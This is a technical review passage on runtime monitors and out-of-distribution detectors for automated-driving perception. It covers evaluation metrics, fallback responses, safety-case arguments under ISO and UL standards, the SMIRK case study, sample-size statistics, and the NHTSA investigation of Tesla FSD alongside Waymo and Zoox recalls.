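The monitor catches three quarters of the frames with errors and raises few false alarms. In simulated driving, it prevents about four of eight accidents, but the car loses 80% of its driving time because one false alarm stops it for the rest of the run. A real car could drive on after a few seconds, so the simulation exaggerates the lost time. It also exaggerates the safety gain, because the simulated car stops instantly.

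### A fuzzy monitor on BDD100K

Salvi and colleagues used the same measures to test a monitor that a person can inspect. It uses driving conditions, such as weather, time of day, brightness and contrast, to predict whether a YOLOv5 detector will miss an object. During training, it groups similar conditions around a typical example and learns a prediction rule for each group. The groups are fuzzy, so a frame can belong partly to one. On BDD100K, the method found ten groups and marked two as unreliable, one of which covers poorly lit city streets on clear nights.

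The researchers compared the monitor with ordinary classifiers and with random alarms. In the first test, they counted any missed object as an error. In the second, they counted only misses that could lead to a collision with a stopped car ahead. All values in the table are percentages of frames.

| Monitor | Any miss: safety gain / residual hazard / availability cost | Hazardous miss: safety gain / residual hazard / availability cost |
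|---|---|---|
| Random alarms | 20.2 / 19.4 / 23.6 | 0.15 / 0.23 / 43.1 |
| Naive Bayes | 18.5 / 29.0 / 20.8 | 0.22 / 0.35 / 39.1 |
| Decision tree | 19.3 / 22.1 / 20.6 | 0.11 / 0.38 / 39.6 |
| Neural network | 3.3 / 44.2 / 5.0 | 0.48 / 0.09 / 76.9 |
| Fuzzy monitor | 1.8 / 39.7 / 1.4 | 0.00 / 0.50 / 3.2 |

In the table, the fuzzy monitor has the lowest safety gain in both tests and catches none of the hazardous misses. This contradicts the abstract's claim that it increased safety more than existing monitors while keeping the system available. Its advantage is that it rarely interrupts the drive, but so would any monitor that flags only about 3% of frames.

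The alarms did better than chance in the first test, where about 55% of them fell on frames with a missed object, compared with about 41% for alarms placed at random among the same frames. Salvi and colleagues attribute the low safety gain to testing only in conditions where the detector was already reliable, but this is hard to reconcile with the detector missing an object in about two frames out of five.

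The comparison is unreliable. Safety gain and residual hazard should add up to the same total for every monitor, but in the first test the sums range from 39.6% to 47.5%, so the monitors probably did not all run on the same frames. The second test seems to contain only about a dozen hazardous frames, too few to rank the monitors. The comparison still shows why it is useful to report all three measures, since the availability cost alone would have made the fuzzy monitor look clearly best.

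### What the vehicle does after an alarm

Ferreira and colleagues point out that most research on monitors does not cover what happens after the alarm. The obvious fallback is a simpler controller that does not need the suspect network, but one is hard to build when the vehicle has no other way to recognise pedestrians. *Connected Dependability Cage* includes an automatic switch to a simpler fallback, but its initial evaluation did not test the switch.

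Slowing down is the mildest response. With hard braking at 7 m/s², a car needs about 14 metres to stop from 50 km/h and 5 metres from 30 km/h. Slowing down also gives the sensors more time to identify the object. But a car that slows for no visible reason may surprise the driver behind, and on a motorway the difference in speed is itself a hazard.

Relying on another sensor works well if mud covers one camera, provided the other sensor does not have the same weakness. Fog, for example, can affect both cameras and LiDAR. For unknown objects, Ferreira and colleagues advise against responses that depend on classifying the object better, since no class on the list is right. LiDAR may still detect something solid in the lane, which is enough reason to brake. If the network is unsure only whether a vehicle is a car or a truck, the system could use the broader class "vehicle". Software can also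 remove haze or raindrops from an image, but it might remove a small obstacle too.

Handing over to a human driver can be dangerous when the situation needs a fast reaction. If the driver takes five seconds to look up, understand the scene and take the wheel, a car at 100 km/h travels 139 metres in that time. Drivers could also learn to ignore handover requests if false alarms are frequent. A robotaxi may have nobody at the wheel.

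Stopping is the safest response to an object directly ahead, but an emergency stop on a motorway may cause a rear-end collision. To stop more gently at the roadside, the vehicle must find a free space there, possibly using the same perception system that the monitor has just flagged as unreliable.

A needless alarm can reduce safety as well as availability. Guerin and colleagues measured this for a drone choosing an emergency landing site. The safety gain was 0.805 when they scored how well the monitor rejected unsafe sites, but 0.108 when they compared the sites the drone would finally choose, because rejecting a good site sometimes left only a worse option.

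Since each response does a different amount of harm, each needs its own threshold. Suppose a needless response causes harm *C*, and a justified one prevents harm *B*. If the probability that an alarm is real is *p*, the response is worthwhile when

*pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*.

In the opening example, one alarm in 5,300 is real, so even slowing down makes sense only if slowing for a real alarm prevents over 5,000 times as much harm as slowing for a false one causes. Recording the frame does almost no harm, so it can have a low threshold. Slowing down needs a higher threshold, and emergency braking needs the highest, preferably with confirmation from a second sensor.

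The alarm also has to come early enough for an intervention to help. *RESCUE* measures whether an intervention helps, not only whether the alarm was correct. One of its monitors had a false-alarm rate of 2.3%, but by the paper's estimate, intervening on its alarms was still worse overall than not intervening. Another raised its alarms too late for stopping to save much time. A test for vehicles should also record whether the car could still have avoided the object when the alarm came.

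### Does a driving agent gain from knowing the uncertainty?

A monitor could pass its uncertainty to the driving software, which would then learn how to react, instead of triggering a fixed response. Grabowsky, Mütze and colleagues tested this in *Does Knowledge About Perceptual Uncertainty Help an Agent in Automated Driving?* (2025) with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. Their agent drives 150 metres along a straight road in CARLA, behind cars that keep braking. It controls only the throttle and brake, and earns more reward for driving fast and finishing without a collision.

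The agent's input is a small segmentation map of the road from above. To imitate faulty perception, the researchers removed the car behind, the nearest car ahead, both cars ahead or all of them from the map. One agent trained on correct maps, another on faulty maps with no warning, and a third on faulty maps with a signal that identified the fault. In the mixed test, the faults changed during the drive.

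The agent that had learned only with correct maps never finished the mixed test. The table compares the other two over 60 drives each.

| Mixed test | No warning | Exact warning |
|---|---|---|
| Drives finished | 58% | 33% |
| Average distance travelled | 133 m | 116 m |
| Share of actions that were braking | 70% | 57% |
| Average distance to the car ahead | 38 m | 29 m |
| Average length of a drive, in time steps | 3,818 | 2,516 |

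Grabowsky and colleagues conclude that the informed agent adapts to the situation and generally completes its task faster while accounting for risks. It did adapt in one drive, where it followed more closely when the signal indicated a correct map and fell back when a car ahead was missing from the map. It also covered about a third more distance per time step. But it finished less often than the uninformed agent in all five test conditions, including the one with correct maps. Collisions that ended drives early may account for part of the fall in average drive length.

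The result does not show that the warning is harmful, because an agent could learn to ignore it and drive like the uninformed one. The informed agent also earned 16% less reward in the mixed test, so training probably had not found the best way to use the signal. The researchers analysed only one selected agent for each kind of training, and another training run might give a different result. The warning was also perfect, whereas a real monitor would miss some faults and raise some false alarms. The experiment shows that uncertainty information changes how an agent drives, but not that it makes driving safer.

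## Building the safety argument

A detector that flags 95% of unknown objects in a benchmark may still let a vehicle hit a mattress. The benchmark may not resemble the road, the alarm may come too late for the vehicle to brake, or the detector may miss the same objects as the perception network. A safety case has to rule out each of these possibilities before it can use the 95% as evidence.

### Binding rules and voluntary standards

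Manufacturers must comply with vehicle-approval law. UN Regulation No. 157, for example, sets binding requirements for automated lane-keeping systems in the countries that apply it. The EU AI Act leaves most requirements for vehicles to the EU's vehicle-approval rules. Rules differ between countries and keep changing, so a developer needs to check the version in force wherever the vehicle will be sold.

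The ISO standards and the American standard UL 4600 are voluntary unless a law or contract refers to them. AMLAS, a University of York method for arguing that a machine-learning component is safe, is also voluntary. In *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) describe the safety work behind BMW's first system that lets the driver look away from the road, which operates in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. They built on the ISO standards but concluded that these alone cannot validate a system at this level of automation.

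ISO 26262 covers faults in electrical and electronic systems. Engineers rate each hazard by its severity, how often the situation occurs and how easily someone can control it. The ratings give an integrity level from A (lowest) to D, or "QM" if the standard sets no special safety requirements. Suppose the monitor's software freezes while an unknown object lies in the lane, in a very rare situation where a crash could be fatal. The result is A if nobody can intervene, but QM if a driver could normally brake in time. Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, warn that engineers often mistake QM for "harmless" and exclude such components from further analysis.

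A network that labels a mattress "road" may have no fault in the ISO 26262 sense, because its hardware and software work as designed. The standard also takes the specification as given. In an example from Werling and colleagues, ignoring a pothole counts as a malfunction only if the specification requires the vehicle to respond to potholes.

ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a fault. The developer identifies conditions that trigger dangerous behaviour, tests the known ones, searches for unknown ones and estimates the remaining risk. That risk must meet an acceptance criterion, for instance that the system is at least as safe as a competent human driver. Abbaspour and colleagues describe how developers then derive measurable targets for each class of scenario. But Werling and colleagues find the standard vague on how to divide a target for the whole vehicle among its components.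 A developer needs to make that division before deciding how good a monitor must be.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, applies to AI in road vehicles. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) describes it as addressing the quality and coverage of training and test data as well as monitoring during operation. This makes it the most relevant ISO document for both label errors and OOD detection. Werling and colleagues object that it, too, assumes someone has already worked out the component's targets.

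UL 4600 covers autonomous vehicles as a whole. In *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026) report that the standard explicitly addresses problems specific to neural networks and requires rigorous justification of safety claims. Based on their own risk analysis, they recommend OOD detection and more varied training data to reduce the risk from unseen objects.

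AMLAS gives the most detailed instructions for a single component. Its six stages cover scope, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment, and produce 34 pieces of evidence. The data for the final verification must not have influenced training in any way. Chen and colleagues criticise AMLAS for concentrating on development and relying heavily on manual work.

### An example argument

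A safety case breaks a top-level claim into smaller claims until evidence can support each one. Chen and colleagues use a version of this method that also records "defeaters", which are reasons a claim might be false. The developer must refute each defeater or openly accept it as a remaining risk.

The numbers in this example are invented. A vehicle drives itself on dry motorways in daylight at up to 80 km/h. The top claim is that it hits an avoidable unknown object less than once in a million hours. Suppose such an object lies in its lane once in 1,000 hours, and the main perception system fails to react to one in 100 such objects. Without a monitor, the vehicle would hit one every 100,000 hours. For the top claim to hold, the monitor must catch more than 90% of the objects that the main system misses.

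A monitor's detection rate on all unknown objects cannot support the claim that it catches the objects the main system misses. In an example with 1,000 unknown objects, the main system misses 10 and a monitor with a 95% detection rate misses 50. If the two fail independently, the monitor catches nine or ten of the main system's 10 misses. If all 10 are among the monitor's 50 misses, it catches none of them, although its detection rate is still 95%.

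| Claim | Evidence that would support it | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard: an unknown object lies in the lane at most once in 1,000 hours | Fleet recordings searched by people, and reports of road debris | The recordings cover only one region or season |
| Monitor's share: the main system misses at most 1% of these objects, so the monitor must catch 90% of those | Tests of the main system on real unknown objects | The main system misses 5% of them |
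| ODD: the vehicle drives itself only on dry motorways, in daylight, at up to 80 km/h | Tests on both sides of each limit | The vehicle mistakes a wet road for a dry one |
| Label quality: label errors do not change the test results noticeably | An independent search of randomly chosen whole frames | Annotators and the detector overlook the same objects |
| Detection rate: the monitor catches 90% of the objects the main system misses | Tests on such objects, none of them used in training or to set the threshold | The test counts many frames of one object as separate objects |
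| False alarms: the vehicle brakes hard without need less than once in 10,000 hours | About 30,000 hours of ordinary driving without such a case | The vehicle moves to a new city or gets a new camera |
| Reaction time: the alarm comes at least 47 metres before the object | Timing on the vehicle's own computer under full load | The monitor detects the object only at 20 metres |
| Independence: the monitor and the main system rarely fail together | Counts of joint failures, separate sensors and separate training data | Both rely on a camera blinded by the sun |

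The 47 metres follow from the speed limit. A car braking at 7 m/s² from 80 km/h needs 35 metres to stop, and it travels another 11 metres if the monitor takes half a second to confirm an alarm. At 100 km/h, the total would be 69 metres, beyond the 50-metre range of the STU evaluation. On a wet road, where braking might reach only 4 m/s², the total from 80 km/h would be 73 metres.

The claim about the ODD needs its own evidence because the vehicle must recognise when it is outside its limits. Abbaspour and colleagues analyse a driving system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel only on suitable roads. If perception wrongly judges a road to be suitable, the driver lets go when the car needs steering. This function had a QM rating under ISO 26262, yet the analysis under ISO 21448 identified a hazard that could cause severe injuries.

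The other claims depend on the claim about label quality, because a test cannot count a miss on an object that nobody labelled. As in any label review, the search for unlabelled objects has to include frames without alarms.

Independence is the hardest claim to support. Hodge and colleagues distinguish "filters", which use the perception network's own features, from "wrappers", which are separate algorithms around the network. A filter takes little computation, but its performance depends closely on the network. Hodge and colleagues describe a wrapper's predictions as independent, but a wrapper that uses the same camera, or has learned from the same flawed labels, may fail on the same objects as the network.

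Werling and colleagues show how much depends on this claim. In their example, a camera, a LiDAR and a radar each look for a pedestrian, and the car brakes if at least two of them detect one. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors miss the pedestrian 0, 1 and 2 times. Allowing for the limited data, Werling and colleagues estimate the sensors' miss rates as *p*₁ = 1/1002, *p*₂ = 2/1002 and *p*₃ = 3/1002. If the sensors fail independently, the probability that at least two of them miss the same pedestrian is

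*p*₁*p*₂ + *p*₁*p*₃ + *p*₂*p*₃ − 2*p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ ≈ 0.000011.

Testing the whole system without knowledge of its parts would take about 100,000 encounters without a failure to support the same estimate, so assuming independence reduces the testing about a hundredfold. But if something like heavy spray blinds two sensors at once in one encounter out of 10,000, the true failure probability is about ten times the estimate, and there is a 90% chance that 1,000 encounters would include no such case.

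### SMIRK, a complete published case

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete safety case for the machine-learning component of SMIRK, a simulated emergency brake for pedestrians. SMIRK assumes that a human is driving. Its operational design domain (ODD) is a rural road in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

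When the radar finds an object that the car would reach within four seconds, SMIRK uses a YOLOv5 detector to look for a pedestrian in the camera image. If it finds one, an autoencoder reconstructs that part of the image. If the reconstruction error is too high, SMIRK treats the object as unfamiliar and does not brake. This OOD detector therefore does the opposite of the monitor in the motorway example. It prevents needless braking for objects that YOLOv5 mistakes for people, and another system would have to brake for a crate.

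Borg and colleagues gave the detector this task after analysing two hazards. Missing a pedestrian is more severe, but the driver can still brake. Sudden braking for no reason can also be fatal, and the driver has almost no chance to counteract it.

All the images came from a simulator, which produced eight human figures and five simple shapes, such as a cube and a cone. The team used separate figures and shapes for development, internal testing and final verification. Engineers who had not worked on the model led the verification, which used 208,884 images. The table gives the main results.

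| Requirement | Limit | Without the OOD detector | With the OOD detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-frame sequences with at least two misses, within 80 m | 1% in the requirements, 3% in the results | 0.13% | 2.3% |

SMIRK meets the limit on false detections only with the OOD detector, which rejected every simple shape. The detector removed 307 false detections, but it also rejected many pedestrians, raising the number missed within 50 metres from 165 to 2,927. This trade-off is easier to defend if the car has an attentive driver.

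Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK meets all its requirements, but their paper gives two versions of the third requirement. The list of requirements allows two or more misses in at most 1% of five-frame sequences, while the results use a limit of 3%. With the OOD detector, SMIRK meets only the 3% limit.

The average also doesn't show which pedestrians the detector rejected. Of the 2,762 additional misses, 2,546 were images of one figure, a male construction worker. If each of the three figures in the verification data appears in a third of the close images, SMIRK missed the worker in about 9% of his close images, above the 7% limit. The developers had trained the autoencoder on people in casual and business clothes, so a worker probably looked unfamiliar. Within 50 metres, SMIRK with the detector missed children in fewer than 1% of images, although Borg and colleagues name children as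 the most difficult group. A safety case should therefore apply its limits to each group of people separately, especially people who work on roads.

In simulated driving, SMIRK braked for the pedestrian in all 25 main scenarios and avoided a collision in 23. In one of the two collisions, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards a car travelling at 58 km/h, so braking barely slowed the car. In 13 further scenarios with simple shapes, SMIRK never braked for the shape. Repeating all the scenarios with small random changes produced no new failures.

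The evidence for SMIRK includes no real camera images, no rain, no darkness and no people sitting or lying on the road. All the simple shapes had the same simplified radar signature. The simulator generated the labels, so the tests don't measure the effect of human labelling errors. The autoencoder could not reliably tell cylinders from people at close range, so the team switched it off for objects within 10 metres. SMIRK also keeps treating an object as unfamiliar after rejecting it once, so one wrong rejection could prevent braking for the rest of the approach. Borg and colleagues state that nobody should use SMIRK in a real vehicle.

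### How many tests a claim needs

Suppose a monitor has a true miss rate of *p*. The probability that it misses nothing in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below *p*, this probability must be at most 5%, which gives

*n* ≥ log 0.05 / log(1 − *p*).

Supporting a claim that the monitor's miss rate is below 1% takes 299 tests without a miss. A claim of below 0.1% takes 2,995, and a claim of below 0.01% takes 29,956. If the monitor misses one object, the 1% claim takes 473 tests.

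The tests must be independent, so 30 frames of the same mattress count as one test. SMIRK's verification data contain thousands of images without a pedestrian, but the only simple shapes in them are a cube and a pyramid, which appear in 40 scenarios. If we count each scenario as an independent test, the absence of errors supports a claim that SMIRK accepts fewer than 7.2% of such shapes, but it supports no numerical claim about dogs or suitcases.

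In *Taming Silent Failures*, Yang and Wang (2025) tested a monitor for a pedestrian detector in a simulator. The monitor raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary runs, and they calculate that the true rate could be as high as 3.6% per run. They call this strong evidence of reliability, but if each run lasted a minute, a 3.6% rate would mean about two false alarms an hour. The monitor also flagged 29 of the 31 runs in which the detector failed (93.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of 79% to 99%).

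The next table applies the same formula to public benchmarks to show the lowest miss rate each could support if a detector missed nothing. None of the detectors described so far has achieved that.

| Test set | What counts as one test | Number of tests | Miss rate supported at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost and Found | Type of object | 9 | Below 28% |
| DriveOSS, scenes with unknown objects | Sequence | 16 | Below 17% |
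| RoadObstacle21 | Type of object | 31 | Below 9.2% |
| STU | Sequence | 51 | Below 5.7% |
| RoadAnomaly21 | Image | 100 | Below 3.0% |
| RoadObstacle21 | Image | 327 | Below 0.9% |
| Lost and Found | Image | 1,203 | Below 0.25% |

Lost and Found seems to support the strongest claim if each image counts as a test and the weakest if each type of object does. For new objects, the number of types is a better measure, because a detector that finds one cardboard box will probably find the next. Images from different places are still useful for testing how well a detector works on different road surfaces.

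### Why nobody can draw a fair sample of unknown objects

The formula also assumes representative tests, in which each object appears as often as it does on the road. Nobody has a list of all the objects that might fall onto a road, let alone how often each one does. Staged objects and web photographs do not reflect those frequencies. Hodge and colleagues point out that measured performance depends heavily on which unfamiliar samples the evaluator chooses, and that rare scenarios are so varied that a random sample is unlikely to cover them well.

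Ordinary driving would give a fairer sample, but collecting it would be slow. At one unknown object per 1,000 hours, a fleet needs 299,000 hours of driving to encounter 299, which would take 1,000 vehicles a month if each drove 10 hours a day. People or another detector would then have to search all the recordings for objects that the monitor missed.

Testing the monitor in the motorway example takes far more driving, because only objects missed by the main system count. To show that it catches at least 90% of these, the monitor must catch 29 out of 29. The main system misses one object every 100,000 hours, so collecting 29 takes 2.9 million hours, or more than nine months for the same fleet. By then, the developer will probably have updated the main system, and the new version may miss different objects. Running the new software on the old recordings helps, although recordings cannot show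 how the vehicle would have moved after a different decision.

False alarms are much easier to sample. Nearly every hour of ordinary driving is familiar, so the same fleet could record the 30,000 hours in the example argument in three days. A single day in one city would not be representative, but the developer can spread the recordings over regions and seasons.

The detection claim is easier to manage if it defines objects by physical properties rather than by type. A claim about "any solid object at least 20 cm high and 30 cm wide" can be tested across a range of heights, materials and distances. It applies to both a sofa and a fallen branch, as long as the detector reacts to their shape. It excludes flat or hanging objects, which need a separate argument.

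Even a perfectly representative sample would not cover deliberate attacks. Pavlitska and colleagues consider an attacker who puts an unfamiliar object in front of a vehicle to cause a crash. The attacker would look for the rare object that the monitor misses, so the monitor's average detection rate would be of little use.

### How much weight a monitor can bear

Some researchers want the safety claim to rely partly on a monitor, with the monitor's contribution quantified. Hodge and colleagues expect out-of-distribution (OOD) detection to be a vital part of a "safety cage", a set of checks around a network. They also suggest using its results as one criterion for deciding whether software is ready for release. SMIRK's safety claim relies partly on its OOD detector, since the system would exceed its limit on false detections without it.

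The opposing view is that a monitor can only support safeguards that would be sufficient without it, such as redundant sensors and a restricted ODD. Hodge and colleagues also give arguments for it. They warn against treating a detector's accuracy as a measure of safety, because a system that is right 99% of the time may still cause serious accidents in the remaining 1%. They consider ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout unsuitable for most safety-critical monitoring during operation. When safety engineers find a part of the ODD that the training data cover poorly, they currently narrow the ODD or change the requirements.

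Yang and Wang also object that OOD detectors give no guarantee. Their own monitor checks explicit rules. One rule, for example, requires the object detector's confidence in a pedestrian within 30 metres to stay above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames. This guarantees that the monitor applies the rule correctly, but not that the rule covers every danger. In both failures that the monitor missed, the object detector had misclassified a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue, with high confidence. Yang and Wang propose a new rule that forbids such errors, but checking it in a vehicle would require already knowing that the object was a pedestrian.

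The main disagreement is over whether a developer can assume that the main system and the monitor fail independently. In the motorway example, the two together may miss at most 0.1% of unknown objects. If the developer can assume independence, about 300 objects are enough to test a 1% miss rate for the main system and a 10% miss rate for the monitor, and multiplying the two gives 0.1%. Without that assumption, the developer has to test the combination on about 3,000 objects, as many as a single system would need for the same claim, so the monitor does not make safety easier to prove, though it may still make the vehicle safer.

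The second view is currently better supported for unknown objects. Small, dark or distant objects are difficult for every sensor, so independence is doubtful. Even the best LiDAR detector finds only about a quarter of the objects in STU's test set. A developer can install the monitor but should give its detection rate no numerical credit in the safety case. The other safeguards must then meet the target alone, which may require a lower speed limit or a second sensor that measures obstacles directly.

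Conditions such as fog and darkness are different because developers know what they are and can record them on many days and in many places. Developers can therefore quantify how much a monitor that detects the limits of the ODD contributes to the safety claim, provided that the tests count its failures in borderline cases such as light fog. A restricted ODD needs such a monitor anyway, since a ban on driving in fog works only if the vehicle can detect fog.

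## Checking detectors in vehicles on public roads

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) steers, accelerates and brakes, but a driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. It relies on cameras alone. Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021 and introduced a degradation detection system, which is meant to warn the driver when glare, fog or dust impairs the cameras. This system acts as a frame-level monitor. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has been investigating since 2024 whether it works well enough.

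### Nine crashes in poor visibility

NHTSA's investigation began with four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. It covered about 2.4 million vehicles, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024). On 18 March 2026, NHTSA closed this preliminary evaluation and opened an engineering analysis (EA26002) of an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. NHTSA must complete an engineering analysis before it can pursue a recall, according to Just Auto's *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe*. Opening one does not mean NHTSA has found a defect in the vehicles.

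By then the count had risen to nine crashes, with one death and one injury. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the closing document of the first stage, reports that FSD did not detect common road conditions that impaired its view "and/or" gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Because of the "and/or", an outsider cannot tell how many of the nine crashes involved a failure to detect these conditions and how many involved a late alert.

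Tesla's answers also revealed more crashes in similar conditions. In each, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The perception system and the monitor that should have caught its failure depend on the same cameras, and in these crashes they failed together. Such joint failure is the main worry about independence in a safety case.

Tesla reported the fatal crash to NHTSA on 27 June 2024, seven months after it happened, and began to develop an update to the degradation detection system the next day. Tesla's own analysis is that the update may have affected three of the nine crashes if the vehicles had had it, which suggests that it would have made no difference in the other six. Even in those three, it might not have prevented the crash, since an earlier alert helps only if the driver reacts to it. In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had deployed the update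 or which vehicles had it. In *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which opened the second stage, NHTSA extends its concern to the updated system and lists six more recent incidents for analysis.

Nine is probably an undercount. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its internal data and labelling had prevented it from uniformly identifying and analysing crashes that happened with FSD engaged, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting during parts of the period. These labels seem to be on crash records rather than training images, but a missing one has much the same effect as an unlabelled object in a test set, because a crash that nobody has marked as happening in fog with FSD engaged isn't counted as a miss.

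### What NHTSA asked and what Tesla has said

On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). One request concerns two components, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker". For each, NHTSA wants the sizes of the training, validation and test sets, the number of examples with fog, glare or dust, the threshold, and the counts of true and false positives and negatives. These questions suggest a classifier with a cut-off but do not reveal what it computes. Nothing public shows whether Tesla uses any of the scores studied in research, such as energy or feature density.

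NHTSA also asks why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime in 2024. A change like this does not affect the detector's recall, but it may make drivers less likely to notice the alert. The agency wants to know what Tesla has done since April 2023 to reduce needless braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes reduced true detections. Testing on crashes alone cannot answer this question, which concerns where the threshold is set.

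Tesla has repeatedly told drivers that the system cannot drive the car by itself and that they must be ready to intervene at all times, according to Ott (2026) in *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech*, which covers a separate investigation into traffic violations. CNA's *House Democrat urges US action over sleeping Tesla drivers* cites Tesla's statement that its systems require "fully attentive" drivers. These warnings only partly answer the allegation. A driver can see fog but may not know that the cameras no longer work well enough in it, and NHTSA suspects that this may have been true of the drivers in the nine crashes.

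Tesla's claims about what FSD can do are harder to reconcile with that position. In April 2025, the company announced a "direct photon-counting" capability that it said eliminates degradation from glare. In its letter, NHTSA quotes a post by Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, saying that FSD "can operate in all conditions", and a company post saying that it can drive in whiteout conditions. The regulator asks whether each statement matches what the system has demonstrated in tests or on the road.

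Tesla's detailed reply to the allegation is mostly secret. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024), Tesla argues that competitors would profit from its explanations of how FSD performs in reduced visibility, and asks NHTSA to withhold them permanently. One later reply has no public version, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025). Redactions in federal crash records also limit what outsiders can learn. Hill and Parkinson (2026) raise this problem in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*.

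Tesla's answers to the July letter were due on 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave the company until 23 September for eight of them, including those on the individual crashes, the alerts and false positives. In October, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) described the analysis as still under way, and by late November there was no news of a recall or of the analysis being closed.

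### Three recalls of driverless vehicles

Waymo and Zoox run robotaxis, which have to act by themselves because there is no driver to warn. Both companies recalled software in 2026 after problems with unusual road conditions. Unlike an investigation, a recall means that the manufacturer or the regulator has concluded that there is a safety problem to fix, but it doesn't necessarily show which part of the software failed.

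The vehicle must detect that something is there, interpret what it means for driving, and respond. An OOD detector mainly helps with the first of these three steps.

In one recall, Waymo vehicles slowed for flooded roads but did not always stop. Slowing suggests that the software had detected something, at least in those cases, so a better OOD score might have changed little. The software may have recognised the water but then wrongly estimated that it was shallow enough to cross, an error of interpretation that calls for better depth estimates. Or it may have estimated the depth correctly and then followed a rule that allowed the vehicle to continue slowly, an error of response that calls for a different rule. Either error would produce the same observed behaviour.

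The other Waymo recall concerned vehicles that entered closed freeway work zones. It is unclear whether the software missed the cones, detected them all without recognizing that together they closed the road, or recognized the closure and planned a path through it anyway. Most detectors in the research literature would have trouble catching the second kind of failure. Traffic cones and asphalt are both familiar, so a pixel detector could correctly give each a low anomaly score even though their arrangement is unusual.

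Similar questions remain about a Tesla crash on 13 October 2026. The car drove through a California freeway closure marked with cones, flares and emergency lights, and hit a parked patrol car. Digital Trends reports that the driver said he was asleep with Full Self-Driving engaged. Investigators had not confirmed this. If he was asleep, a correct alert would have helped only if it woke him.

Zoox's software could miss heavy smoke. This comes closest to a failure of detection and to the problem that whole-scene monitors address, although such monitors have mostly been tested in fog, rain, snow and darkness. "Miss" could mean that the sensors registered nothing unusual, or that the software registered a haze and treated it as harmless. In either case, the recall gives no evidence about how well the vehicle would have responded to a correct alarm.

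As with Tesla, the public record does not show whether Waymo or Zoox uses the scores studied in research, so the recalls are not evidence for or against energy, feature densities or any other score. They do show that a developer who tests only detection could miss the failure that matters, and the flooded roads are probably an example.

### What to log after release

NHTSA had to ask Tesla for most of the information it needed to separate these steps. A developer can have the same information ready by recording it from the first day. The list below is a proposed set of records, based mainly on the July letter and the gaps in the four cases.

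| Entry | What to record |
|---|---|
| Alarm | Score, threshold, software version, the recording before and after, and a reviewer's verdict on whether the alarm was justified |
| Miss found later | How it came to light, what the sensors showed, and when the problem first became visible |
| Response | Times of detection, alert, driver reaction, braking and handover, with the speed at each |
| Label correction | Old label, new label, date, reason, and the results that relied on the old label |
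| Change to the ODD or software | Date, vehicles affected, and the old and new limits, thresholds and alerts |
| Exposure | Hours and distance in each condition, with or without an alarm |

A crash rate requires the amount of driving done in the same conditions, which is easy to forget because nothing happens in most of those hours. Nine crashes among 3.2 million vehicles does not give a rate for FSD in poor visibility, since most of the vehicles' driving was in clear weather or without FSD. NHTSA has asked for monthly mileage in each driving mode, but not for mileage in fog or glare, so even a full answer would not give the number of crashes per kilometre in those conditions.

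Misses are the hardest entries to collect, because a monitor that fails to detect fog does not save a recording of it. Crashes and sudden driver interventions will reveal some of them. Another possible trigger, based on the Tesla crashes, is a vehicle ahead that disappears from the tracker without having turned off the road or pulled away. But these triggers find only misses with consequences, so people also need to search a random sample of drives without alarms.

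Suppose a monitor raises 400 justified alarms in a month. Reviewers check 1% of the drive segments without alarms and find three in which something had impaired the cameras. The estimate for the whole fleet would then be about 300 misses, and a recall of 400/700, or 57%. Because three cases are so few, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 60 to 880 misses, so the recall could lie between 31% and 87%. If reviewers checked 10% of the segments and found 30 misses, the estimate would be the same but the range would narrow to between 48% and 66%.

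Running an update on stored misses is also the best way to test it. Tesla must have done some form of this to estimate that its update would have affected three of the nine crashes. The developer should also run the new version on ordinary drives to count false alarms, because a monitor that raised an alarm in every frame would have "affected" all nine crashes. No public false-alarm count accompanies Tesla's estimate.

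NHTSA asks for four time intervals: from the moment the obstruction comes into view until the system recognises it, from recognition to the decision to stay engaged or hand over, from detection to the alert, and from the alert to disengagement. The vehicle can log the last three itself, but a reviewer has to mark the start of the first on the recording afterwards, because the system has not yet recognised the obstruction at that point.

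At 100 km/h, an alert one second before impact leaves 28 metres. With the five-second takeover assumed earlier, followed by hard braking, the car needs 194 metres to stop, so the alert would have to come seven seconds before the car reached a stopped vehicle. If the log recorded only that an alert was issued, the one-second and seven-second alerts would both count as successes.

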